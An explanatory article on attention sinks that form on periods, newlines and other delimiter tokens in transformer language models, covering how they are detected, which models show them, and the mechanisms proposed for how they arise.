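# Secondary attention sinks on delimiter and punctuation tokens

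## What is an attention sink, and how is one detected?

An attention sink is a token in a transformer language model that receives far more attention than its content explains, from many later tokens and in many of the model's attention heads. The transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models, and attention is the operation by which it combines information from different positions in a text. The best-known sink is the first token of the input, often a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker with no content of its own. Other sinks are periods, newlines, commas and colons later in the text. These delimiter sinks are "secondary" in the broad sense that they come after the first one. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for sinks that first appear in a middle layer and may later fade.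 Here, "late-forming sinks" refers to that narrower class.

### How attention works

A model first cuts a text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each one into a long vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. Every block adds its output to the token's vector and leaves the rest in place:

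$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))$$

The running vector $h$ is the token's residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Because blocks only add to the stream, a very large value from an early block stays there until a later block adds something that cancels it.

Before each block, RMSNorm divides $h$ by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The division removes the length of $h$ but keeps its direction, so two tokens whose vectors point the same way give the block nearly the same input, even if one vector is a thousand times longer. One way of finding sinks depends on this property.

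An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. For the token at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$, and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. That gives a raw score $s_{i,j}$. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into attention weights:

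$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} e^{s_{i,m}}}$$

The head's output at position $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. This attention is causal, so no token can attend to later ones. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of 1.

### Why weights that sum to one produce sinks

Softmax gives every key a positive weight, and each query's weights sum to one. A head that responds only to apostrophes, for example, must therefore distribute a full unit of attention even at the majority of positions, where no token is relevant. Spreading that attention evenly would add an average of irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. It works better if one key scores high against almost every query and has a value vector that adds little. The gap in raw scores can be modest. If 999 keys score 0 and one scores 7, that one key receives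 52% of the weight, since $e^7$ is about 1,097.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run models on endless text. To save memory, they kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, but the models broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. When Llama-2-13B read a 65,000-token book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 5,158. With the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with newlines still gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues point out that all later tokens can see the first ones, which makes it easiest for models to learn to put surplus attention there. The name comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node that takes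 in flow and passes none on. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* notes that researchers had already seen the older model BERT put surprising amounts of attention on periods and on its separator token.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the sum-to-one constraint on attention weights causes sinks. They trained small models of about 60 million parameters with different attention functions. With softmax, 18% of heads had a first-token sink. With an unnormalized sigmoid, which doesn't force the weights to sum to one, the share was 0.4%, and validation loss was slightly better (3.70 against 3.73). When they added normalization to the sigmoid, 30% of heads had sinks. In models of 1 billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalized sigmoid cut the share from 45% to 2.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude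 that sinks stem "at least partially" from the dependence that normalization creates between weights.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) also proves that softmax models need a sink for one narrow task. Each sequence has a BOS token, one trigger token, and other tokens with random content. The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where it must output the mean of the tokens after BOS, including the trigger. If a softmax head gives some fixed share of its weight to a content token where the output should be zero, its value projection must shrink that content to almost nothing. But the head needs the same content to compute the mean at the trigger. A single-layer model with vanishing error must therefore put nearly all its weight on BOS at every position except the trigger. For deeper models, the proof shows only that some layer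 must do so at some position. Attention built on ReLU, which can give a weight of exactly zero, solves the task without a sink.

The task imitates real behaviour. Barbero and co-authors found a head in the model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS. However, BOS is the only token in the task without content. The proof therefore explains why a head needs a token to attend to when it has nothing to respond to, but not why a model would use a period for this when the first token is already available.

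### Detection by attention received

The most direct test is to measure how much attention a token gets. In a prompt of $N$ tokens, the sink score of the token at position $k$ in one head is the average weight it receives from itself and every later token:

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{1}{N-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{N} A_{i,k}$$

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink on token $k$ if this score exceeds 0.3, and report the share of all heads that do. On ordinary text, the first token is a sink in 99% of the heads of LLaMA3-8B and 77% of those of GPT2-XL. Wong and colleagues instead average the score over heads. The choice of method can change the result, because a token that scores 0.25 in every head has a high average but doesn't pass the 0.3 threshold in any head.

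This invented example uses one head and a six-token prompt whose fourth token is a period. The last column gives the weight each token would receive if the query's attention were uniform.

| Query position | Weight on first token | Weight on period | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | – | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | – | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
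| 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The first token's weights add up to 4.3, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.72. The period receives 0.96 from three queries, a score of 0.32. Both scores are above the 0.3 threshold. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would score 0.41 and the period 0.21. The period's raw score is less than half the first token's, but it is 1.6 times its even-split score, close to the first token's 1.8 times.

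The denominator is worth checking because it differs between papers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides by the full prompt length for every token. This makes no difference for the first token, the paper's main subject, but the period in the example would drop from 0.32 to 0.16 and look like an ordinary token. The version above can give misleadingly high scores to tokens near the end of a prompt because it averages over very few queries there, and the last token's score is just its attention weight on itself.

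Gu and colleagues say they know of no principled way to choose the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it was strict and fairly insensitive to prompt length. The measured share still tends to fall as prompts grow, so they fixed the length at 64 tokens.

In *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a threshold that depends on prompt length. A token counts as a sink in a head if its score exceeds $5/N$, five times the average. (Their printed formula sums the attention weights from a token, which always total 1. They presumably meant the weights it receives.) They chose the factor of five from plots in which high-attention tokens stood visibly apart from the rest. For the six-token prompt the threshold is $5/6$, or 0.83, so neither token is a sink, not even the first, which scores 0.72. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens the threshold is 0.0025. At that length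 the first dozen or so tokens would exceed it even if every query spread its attention evenly, because early queries have few tokens to attend to. The rule may well work for prompts like those in the plots, but it doesn't give comparable sink counts for prompts of very different lengths.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives another relative rule. To count as a sink, a token must receive more than some multiple of the mean total attention per token, for example 1,000 times. That example can't be right for most prompts, because each token gives out exactly one unit of attention. The mean total is therefore 1, and no token in a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer can receive more than 1,000.

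Su and colleagues also stress that high attention alone does not make a token a sink. A sink takes far more attention than its contribution justifies, and no threshold on attention can measure that mismatch. The name of a story's main character, for example, may pass every test above even though it contributes enough to justify the attention. The score also depends on the text after the token, as *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so the same period can pass in one prompt and fail in a longer one. The other two tests use the token's hidden state, which later text cannot affect because attention is causal.

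### Detection by activation size

In many models, sink tokens carry massive activations, which are a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. They usually come from an early feed-forward block. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and "at least or around 1,000 times larger" than the median magnitude in the same hidden state. They call this definition loose. In LLaMA2-13B the exact threshold hardly matters, because the two largest values are 1,264 and 781 and the third is 51. In LLaMA2-7B the values fall more gradually, from 2,622 through 1,547, 802 and 477 to 157, against a median of 0.2. Sun, Chen and colleagues count four massive activations there, although the fifth value is above 100 and nearly 800 times the median. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations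 in LLMs* (2025) tightened the wording to require at least 1,000 times the median, and tested each model both with and without a BOS token.

In standard models, the size of a token's activations is closely linked to the attention it receives. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onward most of the attention goes to the two tokens that have them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this link in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first feed-forward block adds to the BOS token. This kept the token's vector at an ordinary length, and the share of heads with a sink on it fell from 85–100% to zero.

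The link between large activations and attention sinks depends on the architecture. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different placements of the normalization step. Their baseline had a largest activation of 3,818 and sinks in 46% of heads. One variant, with extra normalization on block outputs and on queries and keys, predicted equally well and still had sinks in 42% of heads, but its largest activation was only 92, so a test based on activation size would miss those sinks.

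A larger activation does not mean a stronger sink. Training without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) raised the largest activation above 12,000, but the share of heads with sinks fell to 34%. Testing for massive activations can also give a false positive. When Gu and colleagues fed Mistral and LLaMA models a single repeated token, every copy had massive activations, but attention spread out among the copies and no heads had a first-token sink.

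### Detection by direction

Wong and colleagues first used attention weights to locate sinks in long reasoning texts. They found that the hidden states of these tokens were at least ten times longer than average and pointed in almost the same direction as the first token's. They used this finding to build a quick detector, which takes the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and the first token's at each layer and labels the token a sink if the similarity exceeds 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The detector needs one comparison per token and layer, whereas the attention test needs the weights between all pairs of tokens in every head. They ran the detector on 11 model families.

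A sink can be detected by comparing the direction of its hidden state with that of the first token because RMSNorm discards length. A token whose hidden state points the same way as the first token's has nearly the same key and attracts the same queries, apart from the effect of position. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the tokens that develop massive activations differ from one another at first, but their cosine similarity approaches 1 once those activations appear.

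But the test identifies sinks by their similarity to the first token. At a layer where the first token is not yet a sink, high similarity to it is weak evidence that another token is one. At every layer, the test misses sinks that point in a different direction. It would also be circular to count sinks this way and then cite the result as evidence that all sinks share one direction.

Tests on hidden states may not carry over to new kinds of model either. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) examines models that handle several kinds of input, using a related criterion that labels a token as a sink if it has large values in a few channels known from text models. In the deeper layers, most tokens met this criterion. When the question was whether a helicopter was visible, they included the tokens that showed the helicopter.

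## Which delimiters become sinks, and in which models?

The earliest measurements come from BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the 144 attention heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. BERT's input has a separator token after each paragraph. In layers 6 to 10, these separators received more than half of all attention, although an even split would have given them about 1/64. In deeper layers, some heads attended heavily to periods and commas instead. Clark and colleagues note that the separator appears in every input and is never masked, and that periods and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". BERT attends to text in both directions, so these results don't carry over directly to causal models, which write text from left to right.

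### First token only, one delimiter, or several

For left-to-right models, the widest comparison is still the 2024 work on massive activations, the outsized values that usually mark a sink. Sun and colleagues ran a range of models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, drawn from the open text collection RedPajama, and recorded which tokens carried such values. The models fell into three groups:

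| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token, plus the first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, plus several delimiters and some words with little meaning | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

The pattern is most exact in LLaMA2-7B, where massive activations appear on the first token and on the first period or newline, whichever comes earlier. Later periods and newlines don't have them. If the text contains neither, only the first token has them.

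The third group is looser, with delimiters that include periods, newlines and commas, and words that include "and", "of" and "from". Even in these models, not every period is affected. In Mixtral, the affected tokens in a 4,096-token sequence are mostly near the beginning, so most periods in a long text must be unaffected. LLaMA2-70B also has massive activations on digits such as "0" and "2", but only in some contexts, such as dates and years. In a copyright notice for 2024, they appeared on the first word and on a "2", but not on the two commas before it.

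The three sizes of LLaMA2 fall into three different groups, and the 13B model has fewer such tokens than the smaller 7B. You therefore can't tell from a model's family which delimiters become sinks.

The grouping is based on massive activations, so it could miss a delimiter that draws attention without having them. Sun and colleagues also examined attention on single prompts in five of the models (the three LLaMA2 sizes, Mistral-7B and Phi-2) and found that attention concentrated on the tokens with massive activations.

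A second limitation is that the main runs had no beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, so the "first token" was usually an ordinary word. Adding a BOS token did not change the pattern in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, but in Mixtral some of the massive activations moved from other tokens to the BOS token. Sun and colleagues also compared base models with their chat versions. Most chat versions kept the massive activations in the same places, but in Mixtral's they disappeared from the newline. The list of delimiters for Mixtral therefore depends on whether the model is the base or chat version and whether the prompt begins with a BOS token.

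### How many delimiter sinks does a prompt have?

Yu and colleagues counted sinks by attention instead of activation size, using their threshold of five times the average score in each head. They ran Llama2-7B-chat on 100 prompts from each of 18 datasets, which cover multiple-choice questions, text classification and open-ended questions. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, with the rarer tokens combined. The last column divides each count by the number of prompts (1,800) and the number of heads in the model (1,024).

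| Token | Sinks counted | Share of all sinks | Sinks per head and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1,621,135 | 48.2% | 0.88 |
| Period | 958,992 | 28.5% | 0.52 |
| Newline | 636,902 | 18.9% | 0.35 |
| Colon | 65,078 | 1.9% | 0.04 |
| All others | 81,189 | 2.4% | 0.04 |

These are shares of detected sinks, not of attention, so a period that barely passes the threshold counts as much as a BOS token that receives nearly all of a head's attention.

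The BOS token was a sink in 88% of the possible cases. Some of the remaining cases probably come from the first two layers, where Yu and colleagues saw more even attention, and the last layer, where they saw mostly local attention. Those three layers hold 9% of the heads.

Periods and newlines together number 1,595,894, or 0.98 times the BOS count. A ratio close to one is consistent with the LLaMA2-7B rule that each prompt has one delimiter sink, a period in some prompts and a newline in others. If every period and newline were a sink in the same heads as BOS, the ratio should be well above one, because many of these prompts are likely to contain several of them.

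This is an inference from totals, since Yu and colleagues don't report the number of sinks in each prompt. Five delimiters per prompt that each passed the threshold in about a sixth of the heads would give the same total. But the activation results point to a single delimiter, and so does one example from Wong and colleagues. In a text they ran through LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the sinks were the 1st and 11th tokens.

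That rule doesn't cover the colon. One possible explanation is the format of the prompts. The most common sink among the remaining tokens is the word "Answer", with 46,297 cases, and "Type" and "iment" (presumably the end of "Sentiment") appear less often. These look like prompt-template labels, which usually end in a colon. If so, the colon's 1.9% reflects the format of benchmark prompts more than the behavior of colons in ordinary prose.

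### Newer open models

Llama 3.1 seems to lack the delimiter sink found in LLaMA2-7B. Two groups tested the same pair of sentences, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." Sun and colleagues found that attention in LLaMA2-7B concentrated on "Summer" and the first period. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) put a BOS token before the sentences and found that it was the sink in Llama-3.1-8B. The added BOS token is unlikely to explain the difference, since adding one to LLaMA2-7B didn't remove the delimiter sink.

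Two short sentences are thin evidence, but Wong and colleagues tested much more text. They ran their direction-based detector on reasoning texts that another model had written while solving mathematics problems, 30 from one problem set and 500 from another. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found 30 early sinks in the 30 texts and 500 in the 500. That is one per text, so the first token was the only early sink. The texts run to thousands of tokens, with many periods and newlines that could have become sinks.

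Most of the other models also had one early sink per text, but some of the exceptions are informative:

- **Code Llama.** Meta trained these models from Llama 2, and they seem to have inherited its differences. The 13B versions had one early sink per text, as the LLaMA2-13B results would suggest. The 7B instruction-tuned version had two per text in both sets. The 7B base version had one per text in the smaller set and two in the larger. Wong and colleagues don't name the second token, but the first period or newline is the obvious candidate.
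- **DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models.** These had two or three early sinks per text. In the 14B model, the extra ones were chat-template tokens directly after BOS, so they were not delimiters in the text itself.
- **Phi-4.** The standard version had one early sink and exactly one more that appeared two layers later, in every text. The reasoning version had only the early one.

The result for Mathstral, a mathematics model built on Mistral 7B, is harder to reconcile with the older results. Mathstral had one early sink per text, whereas Sun and colleagues put Mistral-7B in the group with several delimiters and weak words. The two studies differ in the model's training, the test, and how the text begins, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Mixtral's response to a BOS token makes the last explanation plausible. Measuring attention in Mistral-7B with and without BOS would help settle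 the question.

A model counted as having one early sink may also have sinks that a direction test can't find. Many Qwen models form further sinks in later layers, on tokens such as newlines, spaces and digits.

All of these models have published weights. The attention and hidden-state tests both require access to a model's internals, which companies don't provide when they offer a model only through an app or an API. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the leading closed models have delimiter sinks, or which delimiters those would be. Wong and colleagues' counts also don't cover open models newer than the July 2025 versions of Qwen3.

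### Translation, diffusion and image prompts

In all the models so far, each token attends to tokens of the same text. Translation models also use cross-attention, in which the part of the model that writes the translation attends to the tokens of the source sentence. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured it in the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They used 1,000 English sentences and four target languages:

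| Target language | Special tokens, mainly end-of-sequence | Punctuation | Language tags | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 78.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 16.5% |
| Kikuyu | 86.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| Somali | 82.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 13.3% |
| Luo | 85.7% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 9.2% |

The pattern was similar for German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, where content tokens received 17–20% of the attention.

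Mutisya and Mugane argue that these sinks depend on which token it is and how common it is, not on its position. That would set NLLB-200 apart from the models in which the first token dominates. However, they didn't test the claim by moving tokens around. The end-of-sequence token always comes last in the source, so its identity and its position can't be separated in this data, and they themselves suggest that its place at the end helps to explain its share. Nor can constant presence be enough, since the language tag appears in every sentence too and receives about 2%. (A later passage of the paper gives the tag 40–45%, which contradicts the table.)

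Punctuation hardly qualifies as a sink in NLLB-200. The source sentences average 22.4 tokens, so a single period would receive about 4.5% of attention if it were spread evenly, and all punctuation together receives less than that. Punctuation still receives more attention than the typical content token, since content tokens share about 12% on average, or roughly 0.6% each if a sentence has 20 of them. NLLB-200 is good evidence for a large sink on a boundary token, but weak evidence for sinks on periods and commas.

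Newlines play a much larger part in diffusion language models. These start with a text made entirely of mask tokens and fill it in over many steps, and every token can attend to every other. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, recorded the sinks in three such models while each produced 30 texts of 128 tokens. A token counted as a sink if the attention it received exceeded the average for the others by 3. (As printed, the formula averages attention weights, and an average of weights can never exceed 1, so they presumably used sums.)

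In LLaDA-8B, newlines made up 37% of the detected sinks, mask tokens another 37%, and periods 5%. In MMaDA-8B, newlines accounted for 18% and mask tokens for 17%, and several chat-template tokens had slightly smaller shares. Dream-7B had fewer sinks on delimiters, with 9% on newlines, 5% on periods and 4% on commas, compared with 32% on mask tokens. Rulli and colleagues describe the newline token as whitespace, but its symbol in their table is the one these tokenizers use for a line break.

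Sinks in these models can also move during generation. In LLaDA-8B, they tend to shift right as the model completes each block of text, so the same newline can be a sink at one step and an ordinary token at the next. They form on punctuation, whitespace and end-of-sequence tokens, which Rulli and colleagues read as a preference for tokens that mark structure, though the equal share of mask tokens complicates that reading. Dream-7B's sinks often start at the rightmost masked token and move left, regardless of which tokens are there. Its developers started from the weights of a left-to-right model, and Rulli and colleagues suspect that this is why its sinks depend on position. MMaDA-8B's sinks mostly stay in place.

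Prompts with several images also contain delimiters, special tokens that mark where one image ends and the next begins. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) reports that each of these tokens draws substantial attention, and that the usual sink receives a smaller share than in the same prompt without delimiters. An image delimiter interacts mainly with the tokens of its own image, whereas an ordinary sink influences the whole input. Image delimiters are therefore a borderline case under the strict definition, which requires attention from many later tokens. Replacing them with a special token that normally opens a chat turn produced the same attention pattern, so at least for that substitution, the position between two images mattered more than the choice of special token.

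## How does a period or newline become a sink?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues give the most detailed answer, having traced how sinks form in open Llama and Qwen models. In their account, a delimiter becomes a sink because it attends mostly to itself in the early layers. It therefore resembles the first token, which has nothing else to attend to, and the network processes both the same way. An early feed-forward block gives the token massive activations, normalization turns its representation into a nearly fixed vector, and many heads attend to the key that this vector produces.

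Most of the paper's evidence concerns the first token. It explains delimiters in one paragraph, without separate measurements, so that explanation depends on how well the comparison with the first token holds.

### What isolation does to a token

Because the first token attends only to itself, the attention block has nothing to mix. Its output is a fixed linear function of the token's normalized vector $\tilde h$:

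$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h) = W_{VO}^{\top}\,\tilde h$$

Here $W_{VO}$ combines the value and output matrices of all heads. The first token's output, unlike a later token's, never depends on earlier text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the fixed map $W_{VO}$ turns the first token toward one direction, the trigger direction, to which an early feed-forward block responds very strongly.

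To find out whether the token's identity matters, they put every token in a model's vocabulary in first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and the share was above 98% in all seven models tested. The same tokens rarely did so in later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings (the tokens' input vectors) had probably changed little during training.

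Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that isolation, rather than position, makes a token a sink. They changed the attention mask in Llama-2-7B so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself, and left the mask unchanged for all other tokens. That token became a new sink, and the same change also produced a sink in Llama-3-8B.

Their explanation is that averaging many value vectors cancels out much of what distinguishes them, so the attention outputs of most tokens lie close to a common mean $\mu$. An isolated token's output lies further away because it involves no averaging. They tested this by leaving the mask alone and stretching one token's attention output $o$ away from the mean:

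$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

Increasing $\lambda$ increased the attention the token received. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink, so lengthening the vector isn't enough to create one.

Repetition can have the same effect as isolation. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out that averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector. In LLaMA-2, they compared the first attention layer's output for a single word with its output for a prefix followed by 500 copies of that word. The two outputs converged, and long runs of repeated tokens became sinks. But a few words, such as "dust", did not become sinks however often they were repeated, so a token with an output like an isolated token's doesn't always become a sink.

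### Why a delimiter would attend to itself

A period in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace its attention to itself back to RMSNorm's learned constants. With $\gamma_i$ as the constant for channel $i$, the squared length of the normalized vector is

$$\|\tilde h\|^2 = d\,\frac{\sum_i \gamma_i^2 h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of channels. The vector is longer if the token's large values are in channels with large constants. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the embeddings of periods and newlines are almost parallel to the vector of constants, so these tokens come out of RMSNorm unusually long.

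In an invented example with four channels and constants of 2, 1, 1 and 1, a token with equal values in all four channels has a normalized length of 2.65. A token parallel to the constants has a length of 3.30, or 25% more. Other things being equal, its query and key are also 25% longer. Its score on itself is the product of the two, so it rises by 55%, while its scores on other tokens rise by only 25%. Softmax can turn that difference into a much larger weight on the token itself.

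This only works if the score is positive to begin with, because extra length makes a negative score more negative. The heads must therefore already match a period's query to its own key. Yona and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the first layer of LLaMA-2, where a token's query and key were close to orthogonal, so each token tended to attend to any token except itself. Either delimiters are exceptions, or their attention to themselves develops in the second layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't report the self-attention weights that would show which is true.

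The embedding also can't explain why LLaMA2-7B has massive activations on the first period or newline but not on later ones. Every period enters the first layer with the same embedding, so its attention score on itself is the same. A second period may attend partly to the first, but the two have the same value vector in that layer, so the output hardly changes. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the second period should be about as isolated as the first, but only the first became a sink.

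Later tokens compete with more preceding tokens for attention, which explains part of the pattern. Suppose a period's attention score on itself is 5 higher than its score on every other token. Its attention weight on itself is then 94% if ten tokens come before it, but only 13% if a thousand do. This could be why the affected tokens in Mixtral are mostly near the beginning of a text. But the added competition wouldn't produce a cutoff after exactly one delimiter.

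A later delimiter might instead lose its isolation by attending to an earlier sink. In LLaMA2-7B, this would most naturally happen in the second layer's attention block, because that block comes just before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activations. Consistent with this, *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports that in Mistral-7B the first period lost its massive activations when a BOS token opened the text, but kept them when the BOS token came after the period. However, this can't be the whole explanation either, because LLaMA2-7B's first period becomes a sink even though the first token is already one.

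Li and colleagues' masking experiment shows that enforced isolation can create a sink, but it doesn't show that periods become isolated on their own. A direct test would be to stop the first period from attending to itself in the first two layers and see whether its massive activations disappear.

### The quadratic amplifier

In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations come from the feed-forward block of layer 2. Oh and colleagues followed a BOS token through the first three layers of Llama-3-8B and found them in the same layer, where the large values appeared inside the feed-forward block before they reached the residual stream. Setting the weights that produce the five largest values to zero raised Llama-3-8B's average perplexity from 8.2 to 122.7, although those weights are only about 0.0005% of its parameters.

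Feed-forward blocks in these models use a design called SwiGLU:

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\big)$$

Each unit in the block takes two dot products with the input, $g_i\cdot\tilde h$ and $u_i\cdot\tilde h$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are rows of the gate and up matrices. It passes the first product through the SiLU function and multiplies the result by the second. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for tokens with massive activations, SiLU has almost no effect. The output in channel $k$ is then a weighted sum of products of two dot products, which makes it a quadratic function of the input:

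$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^{\top} S_k\,\tilde h$$

The weights $w_{ki}$ come from $W_{\text{down}}$, and $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the block's weights. In the channels that develop massive activations, one eigenvalue of $S_k$, here called $\lambda$, is far larger than the others. If $s$ is its unit eigenvector, the expression reduces to

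$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

The vector $s$ is the trigger direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold RMSNorm's constants into the weight matrices that follow, so $\tilde h$ always has length $\sqrt{d}$. With $\theta$ as the angle between $\tilde h$ and $s$, the dot product is $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, and

$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda\, d\cos^2\theta$$

(The last line of their printed derivation has $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which seems to have lost the square.)

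Llama 2 7B has $d = 4{,}096$ channels. A token with a cosine of 0.9 to the trigger direction gets an output of about 3,318λ, and a token with a cosine of 0.05 gets about 10λ. The output is proportional to the squared cosine, so an 18-fold difference in cosine before the block becomes a 324-fold difference in output size after it. For a random direction, the squared cosine averages $1/d$, so the output averages λ.

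The formula describes strongly aligned tokens best. SiLU outputs only about half of a weak positive input, so the true gap is probably larger than 324. The formula also gives the same output for a cosine of −0.9 as for 0.9, but in the actual block SiLU would suppress one of them.

In Llama-2-7B, unit 7890 produces much of this effect. Yona and colleagues identified units 7890 and 10411 in this block, and found that disabling the units responsible shrank the vectors of both the first token and repeated tokens. Li and colleagues later found that the first token activates unit 7890 far more strongly than other tokens do. The unit's output weights are close to zero except in a few channels, including channel 2533, one of the two in which Sun, Chen and colleagues had found the model's massive activations.

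The affected channels share nearly the same trigger direction, so they respond together and in nearly fixed ratios. Published values for LLaMA2-7B allow a rough check of whether a delimiter goes through the same amplifier. The four massive activations in one hidden state were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, across two tokens and two channels. If the two larger values belong to one token and the two smaller values to the other, the ratio between the channels is 1.69 for the first token and 1.68 for the second.

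That is close to what a shared trigger direction predicts. The formula implies that the weaker token, presumably the delimiter, has a cosine about 55% as large as the stronger one's. Partial isolation could explain this gap, since a period that gives some attention to earlier words would turn less fully toward the trigger direction. But this is an inference from a single hidden state, and Sun, Chen and colleagues don't say which value belongs to which token.

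*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces massive activations to a single layer. For the first token in Qwen3-4B, the activations appear abruptly in layer 7, and the paper reports a similar abrupt start in other models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the amplifying block in layer 7 of Qwen3 8B and 14B too, but they found two such blocks in Qwen2.5 7B, in layers 4 and 5.

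Shi and colleagues give RMSNorm a larger role. The first token has its large values in channels where RMSNorm's learned constants are also large, so just before layer 7's feed-forward block, those constants make its vector much longer than those of other tokens. The feed-forward block then produces most of the amplification. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the constants into the weights, so their formula doesn't show RMSNorm's contribution separately, and the two explanations are largely compatible. They also propose a similar effect for delimiters, but Shi and colleagues measured theirs on the first token and at a different step, so their result doesn't confirm that proposal.

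### From massive activations to a shared key

The massive activations last through most of the network because the middle blocks add values to the affected channels that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel the activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the feed-forward block of layer 31, the second-to-last layer.

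The blocks in between receive only the normalized vectors. Normalizing the four values above, under the same assumption about which belong together, removes most of the difference between the two tokens. The figures leave out the learned constants.

| | Stronger token | Weaker token |
|---|---|---|
| Larger massive activation | 2,622 | 802 |
| Smaller massive activation | 1,547 | 477 |
| Larger one after normalization | 55.1 | 55.0 |
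| Smaller one after normalization | 32.5 | 32.7 |
| Typical other value (0.2) after normalization | 0.004 | 0.014 |

Normalization makes the two tokens almost identical, even though the weaker one starts with values less than a third as large. Everything else in their vectors, including whatever distinguished a period from the first word, shrinks to almost nothing. Li and colleagues measured a similar effect in a real model, Llama-2-7B, where the first token's largest value was 263 times the mean magnitude after the normalization step that follows the amplifier.

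A head multiplies this normalized vector by its key matrix $W_K$. Only the massive channels matter, so the key is approximately

$$k \approx \sum_{c\in C}\tilde h_c\,W_K[c]$$

where $C$ is the set of massive channels and $W_K[c]$ is the row of the key matrix for channel $c$. The values $\tilde h_c$ are nearly the same for every such token, so the keys are too. They occupy only one or two dimensions of a head that typically has 128. These models then rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, which keeps the keys of the first token and a period from being exactly the same.

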